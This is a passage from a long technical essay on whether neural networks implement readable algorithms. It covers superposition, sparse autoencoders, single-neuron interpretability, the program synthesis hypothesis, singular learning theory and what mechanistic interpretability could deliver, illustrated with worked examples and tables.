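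This left defenders of networks with a dilemma. Either networks can't explain systematicity, or they explain it by building symbols out of units, in which case the network is merely hardware for a symbol system. Fodor and Pylyshyn meant the second option as a dismissal. But such a network implements an algorithm, which is what many interpretability researchers hope to find.

Smolensky replied in 1990 with a way to store symbols as sums of vectors. Give each role in a sentence a vector r and each thing that can fill the role a vector f. Multiply every entry of f by every entry of r to get a grid of numbers, and add the grids together:

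$$S = f_1 r_1^{\top} + f_2 r_2^{\top}$$

For example, let John be (1, 2) and Mary (3, 1), and let the role "lover" be (0.6, 0.8) and "beloved" (0.8, −0.6). Then

$$S_{\text{John loves Mary}}=\begin{pmatrix}3 & -1\\ 2 & 1\end{pmatrix},\qquad S_{\text{Mary loves John}}=\begin{pmatrix}2.6 & 1.8\\ 2.2 & -0.4\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying the grid by the vector for "lover" gives the vector for whoever the lover is. For the first grid, the result is 3 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 1 and 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, which is the vector for John. One matrix multiplication therefore recovers John, although no single number in the grid stands for him.

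Fodor and Brian McLaughlin answered that a written sentence contains the word "John", but a sum no more contains its terms than 7 contains 3 and 4, so the terms can't cause anything. We can test this by subtracting John's term from the sum, adding one that puts Mary in the same role, and seeing whether the rest of the network behaves as if the lover had changed. Feng and Steinhardt did a similar experiment with sentences about who lives where, and the language models did mix up where each person lived. If swapping a part has predictable results, that part has all the causal influence that an algorithm needs.

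Fodor and McLaughlin had a stronger case when they argued that nothing about vectors guarantees systematicity. A network can learn to use sums like Smolensky's, but it doesn't have to. The transformer that handled "walk twice" but scored 0% on commands such as "jump twice" shows the kind of failure they had in mind, even though changing 257 weights fixed it.

Smolensky's method recovers each part perfectly only if the role vectors are at right angles to one another, or at least linearly independent. A space with n dimensions has room for only n such vectors, and a network may need many more.

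### Two features in one number

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied what small networks do when they have more features than dimensions. The smallest case has two features, x₁ and x₂, which are never negative, and one number to store them in:

$$h = x_1 - x_2$$

The network reads x₁ back as ReLU(h) and x₂ as ReLU(−h).

| x₁ | x₂ | h | x₁ as read back | x₂ as read back |
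| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |

The scheme is exact when at most one feature is active. When both are, they partly cancel, and researchers call the resulting error interference.

Whether sharing is worthwhile depends on how often the features are active together. Suppose each is active with probability p, independently of the other, and has a random value between 0 and 1 when active. If the network shares the number, it makes an error only when both features are active. This happens with probability p², and the total squared error is then 1/3 on average, so the expected squared error is p²/3. If the network instead stores only x₁ and always guesses the average value of x₂, the expected squared error is p/3 − p²/4.

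| p | Error if x₁ has the number to itself | Error if both share it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.0033 |
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.000033 |

Sharing is better whenever p is below 4/7, and the advantage grows as the features become sparser (more rarely active). Most properties of text are very sparse, so two unrelated ones, such as mentioning the Titanic and mentioning integer overflow, rarely occur in the same sentence.

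Elhage, Hume and colleagues found that networks can learn this trick through training. They trained networks to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When every feature was always active, the network stored the two most important at right angles and did not store the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two opposite pairs, each of which works like h. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon.

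Larger spaces have far more room for directions that are nearly at right angles. If we choose directions at random in n dimensions, a standard probability bound guarantees that at least

$$N = e^{n\varepsilon^2/4}$$

directions can fit with no two having a cosine above ε or below −ε. (A cosine of 0 means a right angle.) With ε = 0.1, this gives about 28,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions and 72 billion in 10,000. The bound is loose in smaller spaces. In 1,000 dimensions it promises only 12, although 1,000 perfectly perpendicular directions obviously fit.

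A layer can store more features than it can reliably represent as active at once. Suppose that each active feature adds its own direction, with length 1, to a layer of 4,096 numbers, and that a later layer treats a feature as active if its reading is above 0.5. Each of the other active features adds a little noise to that reading. If 40 others are active, the noise is typically √(40/4096), or about 0.1, and an inactive feature is read as active about once in five million readings. If 400 are active, the noise is typically 0.31 and this error occurs about once in 18 readings.

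### Computing with overlapping features

A network also has to calculate with the features it stores, which takes far more resources than storing them. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, by Kaarel Hänni, Jake Mendel and colleagues (2024), considers a network that has to compute "A and B" for every pair of m features. The obvious design uses one neuron per pair. The paper's design instead connects each neuron to a random selection of the features, with weight 1 and a bias of −1. The neuron outputs 1 if two of its features are on and 0 if only one is. A later layer then computes "A and B" by averaging all the neurons connected to both features.

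If A and C are on instead, most of those neurons output 0, but the ones also connected to C output 1. If each neuron is connected to a tenth of the features, the reading for "A and B" is about 0.1 when it should be 0. With enough neurons and few enough active features, such errors stay small. Hänni and colleagues proved that for m features, the number of neurons has to grow only as m^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors. Multiplying the number of features by a thousand multiplies the number of pairs by about a million, but the number of neurons needed by only about a hundred.

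The errors would build up over many layers, so Hänni and colleagues added layers that push each value back towards 0 or 1. With these layers, a network of width d can imitate a sparse logical circuit about d^1.5 wide, again ignoring logarithmic factors.

Micah Adler and Nir Shavit proved lower bounds on network size in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024). To compute m features, such as m chosen "and" combinations, a network needs at least on the order of √(m log m) neurons and m log m weights. They also gave a construction that needs only slightly more. Merely storing m features can take as few as about log m neurons.

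The reason is that the weights have to specify the task. Consider a network whose job is to put 1,000 features into some particular new order. There are 1,000! possible orders, so the weights must hold at least log₂(1000!), or about 8,530 bits, to pick one out. With 16 bits per weight, that takes at least 534 weights, or a square matrix 24 numbers wide, however cleverly the features overlap. (Hänni and colleagues' smaller count doesn't contradict this. Computing every pair is a single fixed task, with no choice of pairs for the weights to record.)

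Superposition lets a network run a circuit with more gates than the network has neurons. This makes the circuit harder to see, but the weights still need roughly as many bits as a list of the circuit's connections.

### Circles, onions and curves

Most work on superposition assumes the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks encode features as directions or linear subspaces. Researchers who permit only linear alignment maps make the same assumption. The hypothesis often holds well enough to be useful, but it has several kinds of exception.

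Joshua Engels and colleagues (2024) found that language models represent the days of the week and the months as points on circles, as they do with numbers. This counts against the claim that every feature is a single direction. It is compatible with the looser claim that features can also be subspaces, because the circle lies in a plane and a rotation of the whole layer can isolate that plane.

Sun (2026), in *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations*, measured how the activations of image models change as the colour of an object goes once around the colour wheel. Between 84% and 88% of the change came from two circular motions, one going around once and the other twice. The planes of these motions were nearly the same for different shapes. But under one measurement, the motions accounted for 98% of the change in an untrained network and 87% after training, so the circle came largely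 from the images and the architecture rather than from training.

Some recurrent networks store information in a way that no subspace can isolate. Róbert Csordás, Christopher Potts and colleagues (2024) trained small recurrent networks to repeat a list of symbols and found that the networks separated the symbols by magnitude instead of direction. Decimal notation can store a list in a similar way. The list 3, 1, 4 becomes 3 + 0.1 + 0.04 = 3.14, and one can read the first item by rounding down, then subtract it and multiply by ten to reach the next. The researchers called these "onion" representations because the network has to peel off the outer layer to read the ones below. The smallest networks learned only this method, while larger ones used separate directions.

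A rotation can't isolate the second item in an onion representation, because all the items lie along the same direction. Yet any programmer would recognize the procedure "take the first item off and shift the rest up" as a queue. Linear methods fail here because of their own limits, so their failure gives very little evidence about whether the network runs a discrete algorithm.

Curves are another exception. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Wes Gurnee, Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model represents the number of characters so far in the line as a position on a curve that twists through about six dimensions. A straight line would have made neighbouring counts hard to tell apart, and a separate direction for every count would have required far more dimensions. The line width also lies on a curve,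 and attention heads compare it with the count by rotating one curve relative to the other. The count is a variable in the ordinary sense, but the model represents it neither as a set of separate symbols nor as a single direction.

### Pulling features apart

Superposition would explain why neurons can be so hard to interpret. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic (2023) gave up on the neuron as the natural unit of analysis because neurons can respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. In the small language model it studied, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability because the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about what it did.

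The proposed remedy was the sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It turns a list of activations a into a longer list f, then tries to rebuild the activations from f:

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}(Ea+b),\qquad \hat a = Df+c$$

Training penalises both the difference between a and its reconstruction â and the amount of activity in f. The autoencoder therefore learns to reconstruct each input from a few active entries of f, and researchers treat the entries of f as the network's features. In Anthropic's small model, the median entry scored 12 out of 14 for interpretability.

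An autoencoder trained on h in the network that stores two features there would probably correctly find two features, one for positive values and one for negative values. But for the pair (0.5, 0.8), it receives only −0.3, which it would decode as x₂ = 0.3 with x₁ absent. Interference has destroyed the information, and no method that uses only the activations can recover it.

Real autoencoders also lose a lot of information that the network keeps. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated that replacing one layer's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction made a language model perform about as badly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. He extrapolated this estimate from scaling curves, and it applies to the autoencoders of the time. *Methodological disaster zone* points out that autoencoders also did worse than simple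 baselines on a more practical test, AxBench, which measures how well methods detect concepts and steer a model's output.

It is also somewhat unclear what the features are. An autoencoder splits a curve, such as the one that represents character count in Claude, into many features that each cover a stretch of it, and a larger autoencoder splits it into more. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same layer of Llama 3 from different random starting points and found that only 30% of the features matched. If the features were variables of an algorithm in the network, we would expect a reliable method to find the same ones each time. The mismatch might come from the method, but until someone resolves it, a list of features is a poor basis for writing down a program.

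Other researchers decompose the weights instead. Dan Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, looked for a set of components that add up to the original weights, chosen so that each is simple and any one input needs only a few of them. The weights of h = x₁ − x₂ split up as

$$(1,\,-1) = (1,\,0) + (0,\,-1)$$

When only x₁ is active, deleting the second component doesn't change the output, and when only x₂ is active, the same is true of the first. This method separates what the network does to each feature, whereas an autoencoder only separates patterns in the activations, which might come from the data. Braun and colleagues recovered the known components of several toy networks, including one from *Toy Models of Superposition*. Their method took a lot of compute and was hard to tune, and later versions have mostly tried to make it work on real language models.

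### Back to single neurons

Recent work suggests that many neurons never needed to be split into separate features. Cammarata begins with InceptionV1, the image model that made superposition seem likely. One of its neurons responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape that they share. In another famous example, a car feature seemed to spread into dog neurons, from which later neurons could read it out. Cammarata says that no later neuron reads out that combination.

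Cammarata found that changing InceptionV1's architecture, without changing its size or training data, raised the share of easily interpretable neurons in its last layer from almost none to 99% to 100%. In smaller versions of the network, neurons covered broader categories, so one neuron might respond to all cars where a larger network had several for different kinds. The two theories disagree on this point, because the toy models would suggest that smaller networks pack unrelated things together.

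Cammarata's estimate for language models comes from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. Neurons in recent models can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, and the audit counts these two "neuron poles" separately. About 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. Many neurons that appeared to have several jobs had developed them from one. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

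The percentages depend on what counts as one job and how many weak activations one includes, as Cammarata acknowledges. The audit can also miss superposition because it counts jobs separately for each pole. If h were a neuron, each of its poles would have a single job and h would pass the audit, even if x₁ and x₂ were completely unrelated. A high score is therefore good evidence against arbitrary mixtures within a pole, but it doesn't rule out the simplest kind of superposition.

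A companion paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tests whether short descriptions of neurons are useful. Given a description, a judge model could distinguish text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, though similar text would have been a harder test. When the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description, they repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. They also found that some neurons had several unrelated roles.

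Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons output instead of what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The two inputs are unrelated, but the neuron's output is the same. This is why neurons can seem to mix unrelated concepts when judged by their inputs, yet rarely contribute two unrelated concepts at once. If the model stored its features in random directions across the neurons, most neurons would promote many unrelated concepts whenever they were active.

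They also found that making the model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, but that those neurons tend to represent concepts related to the fact. The representation of the fact is therefore distributed but still interpretable.

Superposition could still occur elsewhere in the model. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 MLP layers with 14,336 neurons each. These 458,752 neurons all write into a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, or 112 neurons per dimension, so their outputs would have to overlap even if each neuron served only one function. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects well-trained models near full capacity to have compression in the residual stream, where it is needed much more, but little in the neurons, because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. Linsefors also points out that VPD, a method for decomposing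 weights, found fewer active components in the MLP layers than there were neurons. One would expect more active components if those layers computed heavily in superposition.

A network with readable neurons isn't necessarily a short program. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in one model, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. But *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same rise in loss in 23 open models and found that larger models need more neurons per token, though a smaller share of the total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. Someone could label each of those 286,000 neurons perfectly and still not know how they worked together to produce the next word.

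Other critics are harsher. *Media Monitor* reports that Potts called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that less than 0.01% of the best models' internals are understood. Hilton could be right even if Cammarata is right about neurons, because knowing what individual neurons do is only a first step toward knowing how they work together.

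### Does "distributed" mean "not a program"?

An ordinary program can be stored in a compressed or encrypted file. The compressed file is a distributed representation of the program. Changing one bit can garble everything after it, and no part of the file corresponds to a single line of code. The encrypted file looks like random noise to anyone without the key. Failing to find a variable in any one place in a network is therefore no evidence that the variable doesn't exist.

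The comparison is imperfect, because a computer unpacks or decrypts a program before running it, while a network computes with its overlapping features as they are. Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, is a closer match. In the usual schemes, each operation adds some noise, and the computer has to run a clean-up step before the noise ruins the result. Hänni and colleagues' error-correcting layers similarly clean up noise in a network.

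Interference is a better reason to doubt that a network has discrete variables. In a program, changing x₁ does not change x₂. Suppose that in the network that stores h, x₁ is 0.5 and x₂ is 0.8. If an experimenter changes x₁ to 0, h goes from −0.3 to −0.8, and the reading for x₂ rises from 0.3 to 0.8. The algorithm "store x₁ and x₂ separately" therefore does not correctly describe this network on inputs where both features can be active.

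The network d calculates an absolute difference using two hidden units, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). An algorithm that stores two separate features describes d correctly if the features are never active together, while an algorithm that calculates the absolute difference describes it correctly on every input. Interference is therefore an error only relative to a particular algorithm, since the subtraction that looks like interference under the first algorithm is a correct intermediate result under the second.

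Noise doesn't rule out discrete variables either. A bit in a computer chip is a voltage that is always slightly off, and it works as a bit because each logic gate pushes the voltage back towards one of two levels. What matters in a network is whether later layers remove the interference or pass it on. This makes the disagreement between Smolensky's reading and the program reading something that experiments can address:

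| Experiment | Result that favours a discrete algorithm | Result that favours Smolensky's reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change one variable on ordinary inputs | The other variables keep their values | The others shift according to how much their directions overlap |
| Follow the interference through the layers | Later layers remove it | It grows or reaches the output |
| Look at the network's mistakes | They are rare and have little to do with overlap | They cluster where features overlap or a value is near a threshold |
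| Try to improve the description | A fixed set of variables keeps working on new inputs | Every gain in accuracy needs more detail about individual activations |

The answer can differ between variables in the same network. When Qwen3-4B adds long numbers, its errors cluster where the estimated carry is close to a threshold, as Smolensky would expect. The step that rounds this estimate, however, produces a discrete carry. In the small network that adds on circles, deleting everything outside the five main frequencies lowered the loss. This stray activity reached the output but was too weak to change the network's answers.

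## Whether training favours short programs

Researchers have recovered algorithms from only a few networks, and those networks could be exceptions. In January 2026, Furman made the fullest case that they are typical. According to Furman's "program synthesis hypothesis", deep learning works because training is a practical way to search for simple programs that explain the data. The argument has four premises:

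1. Networks of reasonable size learn functions of thousands or even millions of inputs, although fitting an arbitrary function of that many inputs would take an impossibly large network.
2. Networks generalize to new examples even when they are large enough to memorize the old ones.
3. Separately trained networks end up with similar representations.
4. Researchers have found algorithms inside some networks.

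Furman argues that a search biased towards simple programs would explain all four. This argument is less convincing if something else would explain them just as well.

### Shortest programs

The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A million bits that alternate between 0 and 1 have a low complexity, because a one-line loop can print them. A list of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because a program that prints it usually can't be much shorter than the list itself. The complexity of a function is the length of the shortest program that computes it. Switching programming languages changes the complexity by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates one language into the other.

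In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff turned this preference for short programs into a method of prediction. The method considers every program whose output begins with the data seen so far and gives a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ). It then weighs each possible continuation by the total weight of the programs that predict it. If a 10-bit program predicts 0 and a 20-bit program predicts 1, the first counts for 1,024 times as much. Over any sequence, the method's total error exceeds that of any computable method by at most a fixed amount, which depends on the length of that computable method's program.

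No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction, because no general method can determine which programs will eventually produce an output and which will run forever. Even simplified versions take exponential time, since there are about 10³⁰ programs of 100 bits. Furman hypothesises that training finds the same kind of solution without trying every program.

### Other ways to explain the evidence

DeVore, Howard and Micchelli proved in 1989 that approximating every function of d inputs to within an error ε takes a number of adjustable parameters that grows at least as fast as

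$$\varepsilon^{-d/r}$$

where r measures how smooth the functions are. If ε is 0.1 and r is 2, that is on the order of 10⁵ parameters for 10 inputs and 10⁵⁰ for 100. The functions that networks learn in practice must therefore be special in some way. Furman thinks they are special because they consist of small steps. Mathematicians have constructed step-by-step functions that a deep network can represent cheaply but for which a shallow network needs exponentially many parameters.

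The number of parameters could also stay small without composition. The functions might be much smoother when they have more inputs, which would keep d/r small in the formula, or a function of a million pixels might depend on only a few quantities. Furman accepts that the structure could be something other than composition, so the first premise establishes that the functions have structure but not that they have short programs.

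The second premise rests partly on an experiment by Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues (2017). They trained an image classifier on correctly labelled photographs, and it generalized well. They then trained the same network on photographs with random labels. It learned those almost perfectly too, but was useless on new photographs. Furman explains the difference by saying that a simple program fits the real labels, but only a long table fits the random ones.

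But a much cruder method would behave the same way. Suppose we store every training photograph and give each new one the label of the most similar stored photograph. This gets all the training labels right, whether they are real or random. On new photographs, it does better than guessing only if the labels are real. This method doesn't search for a program. Kernel methods refine it by combining the training labels according to how similar each example is to the new one. Very wide networks provably behave like kernel methods under some training conditions.

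Modular addition is harder to explain this way. The pairs most similar to 3 + 5 are those that share a number with it, such as 3 + 6 and 4 + 5, and all of them except 5 + 3 have a different answer. Similarity is useful only after the network has learned a better representation, such as the points on a circle. The circles appear during training, but in the kernel-like regime representations hardly change. So kernels don't explain this network, though they remain a possible explanation of the random-label experiment.

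A linear map can often translate the activations of one image network into those of another with a different architecture, which is the evidence for convergence. Furman suggests this happens because few programs do the task well, but the similarity could also come from the data. The periods that language models use for numbers appear in a plain count of how often each number occurs in text, and an untrained image network already arranged colours in a circle. Different algorithms can also use similar representations. The Clock and the Pizza, for example, both place numbers on circles.

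The most direct evidence is the algorithms that researchers have reverse-engineered from trained networks. Furman concedes that clean examples are rare, and suggests this is because researchers may be looking at the wrong parts. Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a microprocessor running Atari games and learned little about how it worked, although it was certainly running programs. Their result is a fair reason not to read much into a failure to find an algorithm. However, if such failures don't count against the hypothesis, reverse-engineering can support it but never refute it.

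### Two networks that draw the same skull

A network might also learn a simple function without learning a simple way to compute it. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a picture of a skull from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing their favourites from 15 at a time. A small network draws each picture by computing each pixel's colour from its position and its distance from the centre.

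Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull network in a standard layered form. They then trained a second network of the same shape, starting from random weights, to reproduce the picture. They used gradient descent, the usual training method, and the resulting skull looks identical to the original.

Because the only input is a position, each neuron's activations can be drawn as a picture. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate neurons control the overall shape, the eyes and the mouth. The whole network contains only 24 different patterns. The trained network's patterns are irregular, and the symmetry appears only at the output. Changing one weight of the bred network can make the skull open its mouth or wink, while changing any weight of the trained network just distorts the picture.

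The researchers call the trained network's internals a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network draws the two halves of the face separately, and entangled because changing one part also affects others. They checked whether the choice of coordinates was merely hiding the order, but they did not find it when they changed coordinates or moved the weights in random directions.

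The bred network proves that this architecture can draw the skull in a tidy way, yet training did not find that solution. So a simple function does not guarantee a simple mechanism. It is unclear how far this extends beyond the skull and the two other pictures that Kumar and colleagues analysed. Training covered every pixel, so there were no new inputs on which the disordered network could fail. Gradient descent may not be the cause of the disorder. When Woolley and Stanley evolved networks towards a fixed target picture in 2011, the results were also more bloated than the originals. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the order of discovery matters, because the skull's ancestors were symmetrical long before they looked like skulls.

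They also accept that more data might help, since a network that had to draw trillions of skulls might represent symmetry only once. GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but got the total wrong for chickens, ducks and geese, and GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. We can't tell from GPT-4's answers alone whether it has a single procedure for counting things or enough separate ones to cover every case anyone tried.

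*Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) argues that tidy solutions are rare among the solutions to a problem, so most current learning methods will probably miss them. This argument, like Seiller's counting argument about short algorithms, would be decisive only if training picked solutions at random. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) tries to push training towards tidier solutions by adding an autoencoder that must reconstruct the network's own representations.

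### Where one program becomes another

Furman raises a more basic difficulty, which is that programs are discrete while weights are continuous. Changing one instruction produces a different program, often with completely different behaviour, but a small change to the weights normally makes a small change to what the network does. If one set of weights implements program A and another implements program B, we can change the first gradually into the second, and it is unclear at what point A becomes B.

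The small networks d and c from the first section make this concrete. Both compute whether two bits differ, d by taking differences and c by counting. Both have two hidden units, so we can move every weight of d towards the corresponding weight of c by the same fraction t:

| t | Output for (0,0) | (1,0) | (0,1) | (1,1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (network d) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.27 |
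| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | −0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.27 |
| 1 (network c) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

At t = 0.1, it seems reasonable to say that the network takes differences a little inaccurately, and at 0.9 that it counts a little inaccurately. Halfway, it does neither and roughly copies the first bit. No value of t marks the boundary between the two. If we rounded the outputs to 0 or 1, the function would change at definite points, but those points come from our rounding rule, so we can't learn anything about the steps inside from them.

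Furman concludes that the hypothesis needs a geometric notion of a space of programs, which doesn't exist yet, and looks for one in the directions in which weights can move without affecting behaviour. Suppose a neuron's outgoing weight is a. As a shrinks to zero, the function changes smoothly, but the number of these directions jumps when a reaches exactly zero, because the neuron's incoming weights can then take any value without affecting the output. At that point the network is equivalent to a smaller one.

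### Counting harmless directions

Singular learning theory, developed mainly by the statistician Sumio Watanabe, measures this freedom with a number called the learning coefficient, λ. Consider all the weights near a solution whose loss is within ε of the best. As ε shrinks, the volume they occupy shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ. Here are three examples with two weights:

| Extra loss near the solution | λ | Fall in volume when ε is 100 times smaller |
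| --- | --- | --- |
| w₁² + w₂² | 1 | 100-fold |
| w₁² (w₂ has no effect) | 1/2 | 10-fold |
| w₁⁴ (w₂ has no effect) | 1/4 | About 3-fold |

When every weight matters, λ is half the number of weights. A lower λ means the network has fewer effective weights than it appears to have.

The theory's main results concern Bayesian learning, which starts with a probability for every possible setting of the weights and updates these probabilities as data comes in. If two solutions fit n examples equally well, the total probability of the settings near the one with the lower λ is higher by a factor of about n raised to the difference in λ. With 1,000 examples and a difference of 2, that factor is a million. With few examples, a solution that makes some mistakes can even be more probable than one that fits the data better, if its λ is low enough.

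In *Programs as Singularities*, Murfet and Troiani (2025) apply this to actual programs, in the form of Turing machines. They let the computer that runs a Turing machine misread the machine's instructions with some probability. These probabilities are continuous, so ordinary programs become special points in a smooth space, and one can calculate how the loss changes around each point.

In the paper's main example, a machine scans a string of As and Bs and accepts it if it contains an A. The machine runs for two steps on each of the six strings of one or two letters. There are 30 ways to misread a single instruction, and 24 of them can't change any answer by themselves. For instance, it doesn't matter what the machine writes on the tape after finding an A, because it never leaves the "accept" state. Of the other six, three affect only the input BA, so more of one can offset less of another.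 The loss therefore curves upwards in only four of the 30 directions.

These flat directions depend on how the program works, not just on which strings it accepts. Two programs that compute the same function can therefore have different values of λ, and Bayesian learning can favour one of them even though the data contain only inputs and outputs. Murfet and Troiani call this view structural Bayesianism. If it applies to neural networks, training can depend on which algorithm a network implements, even though the loss measures only its outputs.

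Whether it applies is uncertain. Murfet and Troiani chose their way of making programs continuous because it gives the harmless directions a precise computational meaning, and they say most other ways would not. Nobody designed neural networks to have this property. The geometry also depends on the machine that runs the program. If that machine has a built-in table that lets it skip part of a program, the geometry no longer reflects the structure of that part.

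A low λ also isn't the same as a short program. Murfet and Troiani show that a machine that corrects its own errors tends to have a low λ, even though error correction usually makes a program longer. The learner favours something closer to tolerance of small changes than to brevity.

A later result connects λ to Solomonoff induction. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, consider n examples drawn from a fixed source. Let M be the probability that Solomonoff's method gives them, L the average loss of the best weights on them, and m a whole number that, like λ, depends on the geometry. Under certain conditions,

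$$-\log M \le nL + \lambda\log n - (m-1)\log\log n + \text{a bounded term}$$

The right-hand side of the inequality is the total loss of a Bayesian learner that uses the network. Solomonoff's method does about as well or better because its list of programs includes one that imitates this learner. Furman's hypothesis needs something like the reverse, that the network does nearly as well as Solomonoff's method, and the inequality doesn't imply that.

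### The smallest weights

A theorem from November 2026 connects short programs to weight decay, which seems to have pushed the modular-addition networks from memorized answers to a general method. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* proves that, for a function f with Kolmogorov complexity K(f),

$$\min_\theta \frac{\|\theta\|_p^p}{\delta^p} \sim \frac{K(f)}{\log_2 K(f)}$$

Here θ is the list of weights of a network that computes f, and δ is the gap between the values a weight can take. The norm ‖θ‖ₚᵖ is the sum of the weights' sizes, each raised to the power p. When p = 2, this is the quantity that weight decay usually shrinks. If every non-zero weight is δ or −δ, the left-hand side is the number of non-zero weights. The symbol ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows.

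The proof converts networks into programs and programs into networks. The method that shrank the 1,000-pair network in the first section turns any of these networks into a program. Storing the position of each of N non-zero weights takes about log₂ N bits, so a network with small weights always yields a short program. To turn a program into a network, the proof encodes the program's bits in the pattern of which weights are zero, then adds a fixed circuit that reads the pattern and runs the program. If the formula already held exactly at a million bits, a program of that length would need about 50,000 non-zero weights.

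The theorem applies to a transformer that, unlike a standard one, repeats the same block as many times as necessary and gains one token of working space with each repetition. Kolmogorov complexity also ignores running time, so the shortest program might take impractically long to finish. The network in the second half of the proof is an interpreter with a program stored in its weights. This network has a short description, but someone who looked for the program's variables in its weights would find only an encoded string.

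The theorem is about the smallest weights that exist, and no training procedure can always find them in these looped networks. If one could, we could use it to estimate the Kolmogorov complexity of every string, which no program can do. The paper also finds that drawing small weights at random is not a substitute. As looped networks with independently drawn weights get wider, either almost none has a small norm or almost none ever produces an output.

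Training starts from a random point and has to reach a solution in small steps. Furman tentatively suggests that simple programs lie on downhill paths to more complex ones, so that training can build a program piece by piece. This could explain how training avoids searching Solomonoff's exponential list, but it would also mean that training favours programs that are easy to reach, which need not be the shortest. The transformers trained on the odd-or-even problem, for example, seem to have learned a lookup table instead of a shorter program.

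## What each view implies for reverse-engineering networks

If training favours programs that are easy to reach over short ones, we can't assume that a trained network has a description a person could read. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer networks, have often described an aim that requires one. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2023), Nanda compared the field to recovering a compiled program's source code. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, describes the aim as a complete specification of a network's computation, potentially "as explicit as pseudocode".

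### Where the comparison with software holds

Olah points out that a network has far too many possible inputs for anyone to test them all. Even black-and-white images of 20 by 20 pixels have about 10¹²⁰ possible forms. Ordinary software has the same problem, but programmers can read the code, which doesn't grow exponentially with the size of the input. A network's weights are also a finite description, so someone who could read them wouldn't need to test every input either.

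Any network has a finite description, but that description can still be unreadable. To understand machine code, a programmer has to divide the computer's memory into variables and work out what each one stands for. Olah thinks this matters even more than modularity, the division of a program into self-contained parts. A program whose memory didn't divide into meaningful variables would be far harder to follow than one written as a single giant function.

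A conventional program's memory is fairly easy to divide into meaningful parts, partly because processors work on whole bytes and partly because programmers need to understand their own code. In a network, features have some tendency to line up with neurons, but ordinary training doesn't reward readability. The comparison with software is therefore weakest when it comes to dividing a network into meaningful parts, which is where Olah thinks the comparison matters most.

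Four kinds of description would lead to quite different results:

| What the network contains | Example | The most that reverse engineering could deliver |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A short program | The three-line program for the most frequent letter | Full source code |
| A long but modular program | A language model with many separate mechanisms | A catalogue of parts |
| A program in a compressed code | A circuit in superposition | A translation, for anyone who has the key |
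| Nothing much shorter than the weights | A network that mostly stores unrelated exceptions | Local predictions |

A large network could contain some of each.

### Source code or a catalogue

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. Someone with the source code of a short program could do all of this. But a complete description of a language model can't be very short, if only because it has to include every fact stored in the model.

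Suppose the description has a billion lines. Reading one line a second would take about 32 years without stopping, or 139 years at eight hours a day and 250 days a year. A thousand people working those hours could finish in seven weeks, but each would have read only a thousandth of the program.

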